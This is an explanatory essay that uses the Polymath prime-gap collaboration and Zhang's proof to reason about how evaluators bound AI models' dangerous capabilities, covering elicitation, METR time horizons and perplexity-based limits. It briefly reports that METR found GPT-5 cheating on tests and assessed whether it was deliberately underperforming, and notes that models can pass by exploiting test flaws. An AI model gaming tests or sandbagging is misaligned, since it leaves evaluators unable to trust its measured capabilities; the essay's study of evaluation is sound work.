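# Bounded gaps between primes and the Polymath method: what a shared, steadily tightened bound teaches about AI safety evaluations

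## The prime-gap bound and the dangerous-capability question

A prime gap is the difference between one prime number and the next. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that gaps smaller than 70 million occur infinitely often. Nobody before him had proved that any such fixed limit exists. Other mathematicians soon lowered the bound, many of them through Polymath8, an open collaboration conducted on blogs and a wiki. By 2014 the bound was 246. It stayed there until late August 2026, when a new round of work, most of it done with AI systems, lowered it to 182 in about a week.

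People who test advanced AI models want to know how far a model can get with tasks that could cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. No single test answers this question, and developers, government institutes and independent evaluators each hold part of the evidence. The prime-gap work left a public record of many people narrowing down one unknown number, which raises the question of whether AI evaluators could work in the same way.

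### Primes, gaps and H_1

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. The primes begin 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, so the first gaps between them are 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4. Every gap after the first is even, because 2 is the only even prime and two odd numbers differ by an even amount.

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, the average gap between primes is roughly the natural logarithm of x, which is about 14 when x is a million and about 41 when x is 10^18. Individual gaps can be as long as one likes. For example, let N be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Then N + 2 is divisible by 2, N + 3 by 3, and so on up to N + 100, which gives 99 numbers in a row without a prime. The hard problem is whether small gaps keep occurring however far out one looks.

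Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. In 1849 Alphonse de Polignac made the broader conjecture that every even number occurs infinitely often as a gap between consecutive primes. Both conjectures remain open. There are 808,675,888,577,436 twin prime pairs below 10^18, but this count can't settle whether there are infinitely many, because the pairs might stop somewhere above 10^18.

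Mathematicians write H_1 for the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often. With p_n for the nth prime, the formal definition is

H_1 = lim inf (p_{n+1} − p_n) as n → ∞.

To picture the definition, we can sort all prime gaps into boxes by size, with one box for gaps of 2, another for gaps of 4, and so on. The box for gaps of 1 receives only one gap, between the primes 2 and 3, and other boxes may also receive only finitely many. H_1 is the smallest gap size whose box receives infinitely many. The twin prime conjecture is the claim that H_1 = 2. If every box received only finitely many gaps, the gaps would eventually exceed any limit and H_1 would be infinite.

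Before 2013 nobody could rule that out. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had come close in 2005, as *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014) recounts. ("Polymath" is the collective pen name of the project's participants.) The three proved that some gaps are as small as one likes compared with the average gap at that point on the number line. Since the average grows without limit, their theorem still allowed even the smallest gaps to grow, though more slowly than the average.

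### Why a true bound can be far from the real value

Zhang's theorem and every later bound put a ceiling on H_1 but leave its value open. As MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* explains, H_1 ≤ 246 means that at least one of the even numbers 2, 4, ..., 246 occurs infinitely often as a prime gap, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. That leaves 123 candidates, where Zhang's bound left about 35 million. A larger bound remains true after a smaller one is proved. If H_1 is 2, as most number theorists expect, then H_1 ≤ 246 and H_1 ≤ 70,000,000 are both true, and the smaller bound is more informative. The only lower bound is the easy one, H_1 ≥ 2, which holds because just one prime gap is odd. Mathematicians have so far proved that H_1 lies between 2 and 182, inclusive.

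Part of the distance between Zhang's bound and the conjectured value came from convenience. Zhang used 70 million because it suited his purposes and kept his proof simpler, according to Quanta Magazine's *Together and Alone, Closing the Prime Gap*. One week after his preprint came out, Mark Lewko pointed out on MathOverflow that replacing a single crude estimate would lower the bound to 63,374,611, with no new idea about primes.

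The rest of the distance is harder to remove because it comes from the form of the argument. Zhang and his successors start from an admissible tuple, a set of k whole numbers that misses at least one remainder class for every prime, so that all its shifted members could be prime together. The set (0, 2, 6) is admissible, but (0, 2, 4) is not, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. They prove that, for a large enough k, infinitely many shifted copies of the tuple contain at least two primes. The proof does not identify which two members are prime, so the bound has to cover the worst case, the full width of the tuple, even if the primes are always much closer together.

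This also explains why the record falls in jumps. The narrowest admissible tuple with 50 members has width 246 and the narrowest with 49 has width 240, so the smallest possible improvement on 246 is 240, as Stadlmann (2026) notes in *Bounded gaps between primes*. The present methods also cannot reach 2. Assuming the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, an unproved statement about how evenly primes and related sequences spread among remainder classes, gives H_1 ≤ 6, and Polymath describes 6 as the limit of the method.

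### The main bounds

The table leaves out results that depend on unproved conjectures. Its last column shows how many even gaps each bound leaves as possible values of H_1.

| Bound on H_1 | Who obtained it | Date | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Yitang Zhang | May 2013 | about 35 million |
| 4,680 | Polymath8a, the project's first phase | July 2013 | 2,340 |
| 600 | James Maynard | November 2013 | 300 |
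| 246 | Polymath8b, the second phase, with Maynard | 2014 | 123 |
| 240 | Stadlmann | August 2026 | 120 |
| 186 | OpenAI, with its model GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 93 |
| 182 | GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Romyar Sharifi | September 2026 | 91 |

A group made most of the numerical progress in roughly the first ten weeks. Terence Tao, who set up the project, told Quanta Magazine, "At times, the bound was going down every thirty minutes." Maynard was a postdoctoral researcher working alone when he found a different and simpler argument that lowered the bound from 4,680 to 600. Tao independently arrived at a similar method at about the same time. Maynard then joined the second phase of the project. Even in the years when the collaboration was most active, individuals set two of the four records, and those two brought the largest changes of method.

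Stadlmann presented her bound of 240 as a proof of concept and believes the same method could lower the bound further with more computing resources. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* is dated 30 August 2026, one day before her preprint, but the company released it in early September. Other manuscripts from the same days reached 236 and 212. *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (Sharifi, 2026), dated 4 September, has the lowest bound, 182, and lists GPT-6 Astra as author. MathWorld's list of bounds stops at 186. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026), an October paper on the related problem of gaps that span three or more primes, credits Stadlmann with 240 and cites several other preprints on improved bounds, including OpenAI's but not Sharifi's.

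### Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and elicitation

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could enable severe harm. Standard examples are helping an untrained person make a biological weapon and carrying out a major cyberattack. The term covers anything a model can do, even if it usually doesn't do it. A model that refuses every request for attack software may still be able to write it, and a user who bypasses the refusals or trains them away can then use that ability.

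Developers tie their precautions to capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, which it could do by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. The policy requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases such a model.

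This threshold is described in words, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a target was "reasonably" well defended. Researchers working on prime gaps didn't have this problem, because their bound was a number and everyone could agree that 4,680 improved on 70 million.

Developers and outside testers measure what a model can do by running tests called evaluations. For the cybersecurity threshold, an evaluator might build a copy of a company's computer network, instruct the model to break in, and record how far it gets. The result depends on the model and on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to get the model to show what it can do. Elicitation includes the wording of the instructions, the software tools the model may use, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and the number of attempts.

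The number of attempts alone can change the finding. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in once in twenty tries on average. An evaluator who runs the test once will probably record a failure, but one who runs fifty independent tries has a chance of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of seeing at least one success. The second evaluator's figure may well be more relevant, since a real attacker can often try again too. Better tools or fine-tuning could also raise the success rate of each try, and nobody can be sure of having found the best combination.

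A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If the model breaks into the test network, the evaluator has established that its capability reaches at least that level. If it doesn't, the evaluator has learned only that the model failed under that amount of elicitation. But a developer who wants to release the model needs assurance that it stays below the threshold even when other people try harder than the evaluators did. Tests readily provide a lower bound on capability, while the release decision requires an upper bound. In the prime-gap problem, the lower bound of 2 on H_1 was trivial, so mathematicians spent all their effort on the upper bound.

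### The question

Can many parties jointly narrow the uncertainty about an AI model's dangerous capability, as mathematicians tightened the bound on H_1? No published work appears to draw this comparison, so it remains an argument to be tested.

The comparison between bounding prime gaps and evaluating dangerous capabilities has some merit. In both cases, the quantity of interest cannot be determined directly, partial results are still useful, and the work calls for skills that one person rarely has. The prime-gap bound needed experts on the distribution of primes and programmers who could search for narrow tuples. A thorough test of a model's ability to attack computer networks needs people who know how real intrusions work, people who can build good tools for the model, and people who can fine-tune it. A result from any one of them could change the overall estimate.

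The two problems differ in serious ways, though. H_1 is a fixed number, and a correct proof that H_1 ≤ 246 will stay correct. An AI model's measured capability depends on how evaluators elicit it, and the developer may replace the model within months. Anyone could try to improve Zhang's proof, but developers keep most models private, and evaluators often have good reason to withhold their test material and results. Mathematicians can settle disputes by checking a proof line by line, or sometimes with software such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Evaluators have no comparable way to check a claim that a model can't do something.

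The 2013 collaboration began after Zhang, working alone, had produced a complete proof with a definite numerical bound. The bound was very loose, but Zhang had written out each step, so others could examine the proof and Lewko could find a crude estimate to replace. An AI developer who reports that a model "did not reach the threshold in our tests" gives outsiders much less to work with, unless the report also explains how those tests imply a limit on what the model could do when other people use it.

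## Choosing a quantity that every contribution can tighten

Zhang's successors could add to his result without agreeing on a plan, because all of them were lowering a ceiling on the same fixed number. If n people prove that H_1 is at most b_1, b_2, ..., b_n, then

H_1 ≤ min(b_1, b_2, ..., b_n).

The smallest bound becomes the record, and the others remain true. A weak contribution does no harm, since a proof today that H_1 ≤ 1,000 would leave the record at 182. It also doesn't matter how a bound was proved. Maynard's bound of 600 replaced the project's 4,680 although he had used a different argument, and nobody had to reconcile the two arguments.

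Even very small improvements were therefore worth posting. After Lewko's remark on MathOverflow, the mathematician Tim Trudgian changed another detail of Zhang's argument and reached 59,874,594. Scott Morrison then used a computer to get 59,470,640, an improvement of less than 1%, and Tao's quick calculation suggested 58,885,998. As Polymath recounts, these gains came from reading the first two pages of a 56-page paper. They left Zhang's value of k, the number of members in the tuple, at 3,500,000. Participants who read further lowered k to 2,947,442, which reduced the bound to 48,112,378, and within a few days they had cut both figures roughly tenfold.

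The minimum rule assumes that every proof is valid. A mistaken proof of a small bound would displace correct proofs of larger ones. When János Pintz released a preprint in June 2013 that improved the constants throughout Zhang's argument, participants went through it within a day or two and corrected some arithmetic errors. The bound fell to about 280,000.

### A model's capability as one number

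To work in the same way, AI evaluators would need a number of the same kind. Suppose they agree on a fixed test, such as a simulated break-in with ten steps, and let the score be the number of steps that the model completes. Write M for the model, e for an elicitation method, and s(M, e) for the score that M reaches with that method. The model's capability on this test is then

C(M) = max s(M, e), taken over all elicitation methods e.

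In words, C(M) is the highest score that anyone could get out of the model.

"All methods" needs a limit, because enough fine-tuning could turn M into a different model. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at this when it ended. Yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. An evaluator who counted that much extra training as elicitation would be measuring what M could become. A workable definition would include only methods within a stated budget, such as what a criminal group could do with a million dollars. A larger budget may raise C(M) and makes it harder to bound.

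Each test gives a lower bound on C(M), and pooled tests give the largest of these:

C(M) ≥ max(s(M, e_1), s(M, e_2), ..., s(M, e_n)).

If three evaluators get the model through four, six and three steps, then C(M) is at least six. The result of three doesn't weaken the result of six. The same rule applies to the prime-gap bound, except that here the record can only rise. The rule is exact for things that a model has demonstrably done. Success rates are harder to combine because the highest of many estimates is often high by chance, and evaluators need statistical pooling to correct for that.

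Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI capability has no good scale like Celsius for temperature, where each extra unit always represents the same amount of change. This objection doesn't affect the maximum rule, which uses only the order of the scores. It does count against a developer's claim that a model is comfortably below a threshold, because a model that completes six steps out of ten could be far from a full attack, or it could be missing one trick that would let it complete the other four.

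### The second unknown

A safety claim also needs a threshold to compare C(M) with. Let T be the score at which severe harm becomes likely. The developer wants to show that C(M) < T, but nobody knows either number exactly. The developer therefore needs an upper bound U on C(M) and a lower bound L on T, with U below L. If the evidence shows that C(M) is at most seven and that severe harm is unlikely below nine, the argument works. If severe harm might become likely at six, the argument fails, even though the model is the same.

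Developers' capability thresholds don't supply T, because they describe the danger in words. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Forum also outlines a type of trial that comes closer to a number. Novices attempt simulated core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and the evaluator measures how much access raises their success rate, but someone must still decide how large an increase is too large.

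More testing of M does not help estimate T, because T depends on attackers and defenders in the outside world. The prime-gap project had no second number to estimate. Every reduction in the bound on H_1 was progress, whether or not it reached a particular target.

### Why a success is easier to check than an impossibility

A single example can prove some claims. For instance, 83 × 97 = 8,051 shows that 8,051 is not prime, and anyone can check the multiplication. Mathematicians call such an example a witness. A successful break-in is a witness for the claim that C(M) is at least ten. Other people can confirm that the model succeeded from the instructions, the tools and a record of the run, without knowing how many earlier attempts failed.

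The claim that C(M) is at most seven covers every elicitation method, including those nobody has tried. Similarly, the claim that 8,053 is prime means that no smaller number except 1 divides it. We can check this by trying only the 24 primes up to 89, because if 8,053 had such a divisor, it would have a prime divisor no larger than its square root, about 89.7. But evaluators can't list all the possible prompts, tools and fine-tuning runs, and no known result lets them conclude that if 24 well-chosen methods fail, all others will too.

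A claim that covers infinitely many cases can still be proved. H_1 ≤ 246 is a claim about infinitely many primes, and it followed from a theory of how primes are distributed. If evaluators had valid arguments for upper bounds on C(M), they could combine them with the minimum rule, as mathematicians do. Failed tests, however many there are, don't provide such an argument without some further reason to think that the untried methods would fail too. Evaluators can therefore work together to tighten lower bounds on C(M), but they can't do the same for upper bounds until someone produces a first argument that a model lacks an ability.

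Successes need checking too, since a model can reach a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Reviewers can often detect a false success in the record of the run, but METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it to trust that the model's failures were real.

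### How much elicitation changes the result

The gap between an ordinary test and C(M) is hard to know, but METR has published one comparison that shows how far a routine change of method can move the result. The comparison measures models by their time horizons, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes about half the time. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster than the person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours.

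To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates instead. It runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model has a 20% chance on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute task.

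METR (2026) described its move from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The two differ in their scaffolds, the prompts and tools that surround a model during a test. METR compared how five models did on the same tasks in both.

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | 50% horizon with Inspect (minutes) | Higher figure exceeds lower by |
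|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 7% |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher task scores with Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. The 34% difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance, since its 95% interval under Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes. METR also ran three of the models on an enlarged set of tasks, where the two set-ups gave nearly the same results, with o3 at 116 and 119 minutes.

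These effects are modest, but METR was replacing one competent set-up with another, not looking for the best possible method, and the comparison involved no fine-tuning. METR's normal procedure also stops well short of an exhaustive search. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators choose a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then launch six runs of each task in the main set. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Someone with a specific target and several months could try much more.

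The table offers some support for testing by many parties. Vivaria gave the higher figure for three of the five models and Inspect for the other two, so an evaluator who used only one set-up would have missed the higher figure for some models, though part of that pattern is surely noise.

### More successes can lower a time horizon

Time horizons are useful for following a trend, but they would make a poor shared record because strictly better results can lower them. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) changed every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter one. The bound on H_1 doesn't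 have this problem, because no correct contribution can raise it.

The choice of tasks also changes the estimate. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes for existing models mainly to the new tasks and random noise. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

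An average can also hide the results that matter most for safety. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker needs only one task that the model can do, and that task may take a person much longer than the model's horizon.

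A simpler record would list each task and whether anyone has got the model to complete it. Evaluators could add a success or a new task without affecting earlier entries, the same property that made H_1 so easy to share. The list would be less convenient than a single number, but it could still supply the data for a time horizon.

### A moving target

H_1 stayed the same while mathematicians worked on it, so even a twelve-year pause after 2014 did not undo their progress, but the abilities of the best AI models change while researchers are measuring them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. At METR's rate, horizons would grow almost fivefold during the roughly eight months of intense activity in Polymath8's second phase.

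People who follow the field closely have underestimated this pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks left to tell strong models apart, which suggests the test was close to saturation.

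The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were off by as much as people typically differ. This is less helpful for a safety threshold than the reverse would be, because the decision depends on the level.

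There is also dispute over how far the horizons apply outside the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam mainly criticizes the projections, but METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Results were weaker on the tasks in its November update that call for judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model can therefore advance quickly on one dangerous task and slowly on another, so each task would need its own C(M).

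### Measuring the model without elicitation

Some researchers have looked for a quantity that doesn't depend on how hard the tester tries. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, or equivalently by perplexity. To calculate the loss, one gives the model a text it has not seen and notes the probability p_i that it assigned to each successive token, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For N tokens,

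loss = −(1/N) (log p_1 + log p_2 + ... + log p_N).

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is a single number for a given model and text, so there is no need to search for the method that maximizes it. Pachocki suggested that developers commit not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

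In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss curve too. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but finds that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would need to mitigate. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of that stage instead. Each company also measures loss on its own data in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

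A model can improve greatly with little change in its loss, as OpenAI's own history shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, though OpenAI concedes that its sample of test text is small.

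A company could also make a capable model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to any text with a Z in it. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might again need elicitation, in this case extra training that brings out hidden abilities. Larsen and his coauthors still favor the proposal as one part of a slowdown.

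### Freezing the model

Evaluators could address the moving target more directly by tying every bound to one frozen version of a model. They could publish a digital fingerprint of its weights, the numbers set during training, so that everyone knows which M a result refers to. For a fixed test and a fixed set of methods, C(M) is then as constant as H_1, and a success demonstrated in December still counts the following June. This also suits release decisions, which concern a particular version.

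Both bounds need new evidence for the next version of M. If M completed six steps, its successor probably can too, but the developer may have removed some abilities on purpose, so even the lower bound needs a new test. An upper bound on M doesn't limit what a stronger successor can do. Evaluators could save a good deal of work by reusing their tasks and tools, but they may still fall behind. When METR last updated its list in May 2026, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon.

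People can find ways to get more out of a model after its weights are frozen. New scaffolds can raise the best known score of an old model, and a fixed budget may buy more fine-tuning next year than today. If the developer has released the weights, anyone can keep trying, and the developer can't withdraw the model. The harm level T can also change. It rises when companies fix the flaws an attack relies on, and falls when attackers get better tools of their own. Suppose a model can complete the first eight steps of the break-in and someone starts selling cheap software that does the last two. With that software, the model is enough for a full attack, even though its weights and score haven't changed.

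## Getting a first complete argument: Zhang's bound of 70 million

Evaluators can't yet prove any useful upper bound on what a model can do, even a loose one. Until May 2013 number theorists had no upper bound on H_1 either, but they knew what result would give them one. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had shown in 2005 that a slight improvement to one theorem about the distribution of primes would prove that H_1 is finite. Zhang proved a version of that improvement, which completed the argument and gave a bound of 70 million.

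### Admissible tuples

Zhang's theorem is about tuples of numbers whose entries are all shifted by the same amount. Shifting (0, 2, 6) by n gives n, n + 2 and n + 6, which are all prime when n is 5 (5, 7, 11), 11 (11, 13, 17) or 17 (17, 19, 23). The tuple (0, 2, 4) gives three primes only when n is 3 (3, 5, 7).

The tuple (0, 2, 4) isn't admissible because its members leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3, which are all the possible remainders. The members of (0, 2, 6) leave only 0 and 2, so when n leaves remainder 2, as 5, 11 and 17 do, none of n, n + 2 and n + 6 is a multiple of 3.

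The condition covers every prime, but we only need to check primes up to k, because k numbers can't leave p different remainders if p is larger than k. For (0, 2, 6), those primes are 2 and 3. The three numbers all leave remainder 0 on division by 2, and they leave remainders 0, 2 and 0 on division by 3. They miss remainder 1 in both cases, so the tuple is admissible.

Mathematicians expect that every admissible tuple has infinitely many shifts made up entirely of primes. For (0, 2), this is the twin prime conjecture. Nobody has proved the expectation for any particular tuple with more than one member. Zhang (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, proved the weaker result that if an admissible tuple has at least 3,500,000 members, then infinitely many of its shifts contain at least two primes. H_1 is therefore at most the width of any such tuple.

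### Making the average exceed one prime

To find a shift with two primes, Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım tried to show that the shifts contain more than one prime on average. Let N(n) be the number of primes among n + h_1, ..., n + h_k. Give each n a sieve weight w(n), which may be zero but not negative, and add up

S = Σ w(n) (N(n) − 1), for n from x to 2x.

S can be positive only if N(n) − 1 is positive for some n, which means that at least one shift contains two primes. If S is positive for every large x, there are infinitely many such shifts.

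The choice of weights can decide the outcome even in a small case. For the tuple (0, 2, 6), with n running from 10 to 19, even values of n give no primes, and the odd values 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 give 3, 2, 1, 3 and 1. If every n has weight 1, the ten shifts contain ten primes in total, so S = 10 − 10 = 0, which doesn't show that any shift contains two primes. If even n have weight 0 and odd n have weight 1, S = 10 − 5 = 5, which is positive, so some shift must contain at least two primes.

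Such a simple weight fails for large x because primes thin out. With equal weights, a shift of a k-member tuple contains about k/log x primes on average, which falls towards zero as x grows. Ignoring even n only doubles this average. If we instead gave weight only to those n for which every member of the shift is prime, the average would be k, but nobody could calculate S without already knowing how often this happens. *Gaps between primes* (Maynard, 2019) describes the task as choosing a random n so that primes are likely but their expected number can still be calculated.

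Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım used weights of the form

w(n) = ( Σ μ(d) (log(D/d))^(k+ℓ) )²,

where d runs over the divisors of the product (n + h_1)(n + h_2)...(n + h_k) up to a cutoff D. The factor μ(d) is 1 if d has an even number of prime factors, −1 if it has an odd number, and 0 if some prime divides d more than once. The whole number ℓ can be adjusted to get the best result. Squaring keeps the weight from being negative. When the product has many small prime factors, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the weights favor those n whose shifts have few prime factors.

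### The barrier at one half

To calculate S with these weights, we need to know how many primes leave a given remainder when divided by d. For d = 10, all primes except 2 and 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, with about a quarter ending in each. In general, one expects the primes to be spread about equally among the remainders that have no common factor with d. The calculation needs this even spread for very many values of d at once, up to D², because squaring the sum combines the divisors in pairs.

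Primes up to x have level of distribution θ if they are evenly spread, on average over d, for d up to just under x^θ. In 1965 Enrico Bombieri and A. I. Vinogradov proved that θ can be 1/2. Their theorem allows a few exceptional d as long as the total error is small. Because they averaged over d, they did not need the generalized Riemann hypothesis. According to Green's lecture notes *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014), proving the same result for every d up to about x^(1/2) would amount to proving that hypothesis.

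Since D² can be at most about x^θ, a higher level allows a higher cutoff. The main formulas of the method, as Zhang restates them, then combine to give

average number of primes ≈ k/(k + 2ℓ + 1) × (2ℓ + 1)/(2ℓ + 2) × 2θ.

At θ = 1/2 the last factor is 1, and both fractions are below 1 for every k and ℓ, so the average is also below 1. With k = 1,000,000 and ℓ = 500, it is about 0.998. A longer tuple can bring the average closer to 1 but never above it. If θ exceeds 1/2 by any fixed amount, however small, a long enough tuple raises the average above 1, which makes H_1 finite.

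Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım described their result as "within a hair's breadth" of bounded gaps. Their bound was conditional, meaning that it holds only if an unproved assumption is true. The strongest version of the assumption, the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, gave them H_1 ≤ 16. Without some version of this assumption they had no bound, and this was still true eight years later.

### How Zhang passed one half

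In the 1980s Bombieri, Étienne Fouvry, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec, working in various combinations, had already gone beyond 1/2, reaching levels as high as 4/7. But they had to fix the remainder in advance, while the prime-gap method uses remainders that change with d. According to Green, Zhang modified both their work and the prime-gap method until the two could be combined.

Zhang kept only divisors d whose prime factors are all smaller than x^ϖ, with ϖ = 1/1168, and let d go up to x^(1/2 + 2ϖ). For example, if x is 10^11,680, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers d up to about 10^5,840. Zhang went up to 10^5,860, but only for d whose prime factors are all below 10^10.

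This restriction is useful only because the discarded divisors matter little to S. Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz had already published that observation, and Zhang found it independently. But nobody had proved that primes are spread evenly enough for the remaining divisors.

Small prime factors help because they make a number easy to split. For example, to write 30,030 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 as r × q with r a little below 300, we multiply the prime factors in order until the next one would take us past 300. This gives r = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 and q = 11 × 13 = 143. With this method, r falls short of the target by at most a factor of the next prime, so if all the primes are small, r can be close to any size we like. By contrast, 30,029 is prime, so it splits only as 1 × 30,029.

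Zhang needed this freedom to control the errors in his count of primes. For one difficult group of errors, the calculation leads to sums of about d³ complex numbers, all of size 1 but pointing in different directions. If the directions were random, the total would have size about d^(3/2), the square root of the number of terms. Pierre Deligne's work from the 1970s implies that these sums are about that small, which is as good as anyone could expect. But Green explains that this bound is still slightly too weak to make up for losses elsewhere in the argument.

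Zhang wrote d as q × r so that he could treat the two parts differently. He arranged the calculation so that the part belonging to r cancelled down to about r, much better than the r^(3/2) that random directions would give. This reduced the total from (qr)^(3/2) to about q^(3/2) × r. He could choose the size of r, and the saved factor of r^(1/2) was enough to complete the proof.

### Where 70 million came from

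We can now put Zhang's numbers into the formula for the average. His level of distribution for the divisors he kept was 1/2 + 2/1168, or 1/2 + 1/584, so the last factor is 1 + 1/292. He chose k = 3,500,000 and ℓ = 180, which gives

0.99990 × 0.99724 × 1.00342 ≈ 1.00055.

A shift of his tuple therefore contains slightly more than one prime on average, with a surplus of about one part in 1,800. This surplus is enough, even after accounting for the effect of the discarded divisors, because S only has to be positive.

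Zhang's tuple was much longer than the formula requires. With ℓ = 292, a tuple of about 342,000 members would bring the average just above 1. The longer tuple made the discarded terms easier to bound, and Zhang called his condition on k "crude". He also wrote that some of his supporting results might not be as strong as possible, though they were adequate for the proof.

Zhang then needed an admissible tuple with k = 3,500,000 members, so he took k primes larger than k. Such a tuple is always admissible. No prime up to k divides any of its members, so remainder 0 is missing for each of those primes. A prime larger than k has more possible remainders than the tuple has members, so at least one is missing there too. There are more than 3,500,000 primes between 3.5 million and 70 million, so the tuple's width is less than 70 million.

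That range contains over 300,000 more primes than Zhang needed. If we stop at the last one required, we get 63,374,611, the bound Lewko pointed out. This is the largest member of the tuple. Subtracting the smallest member, 3,500,017, gives the tuple's width, 59,874,594, which was Trudgian's bound. Neither correction required knowledge of Deligne's work, or even of sieve weights.

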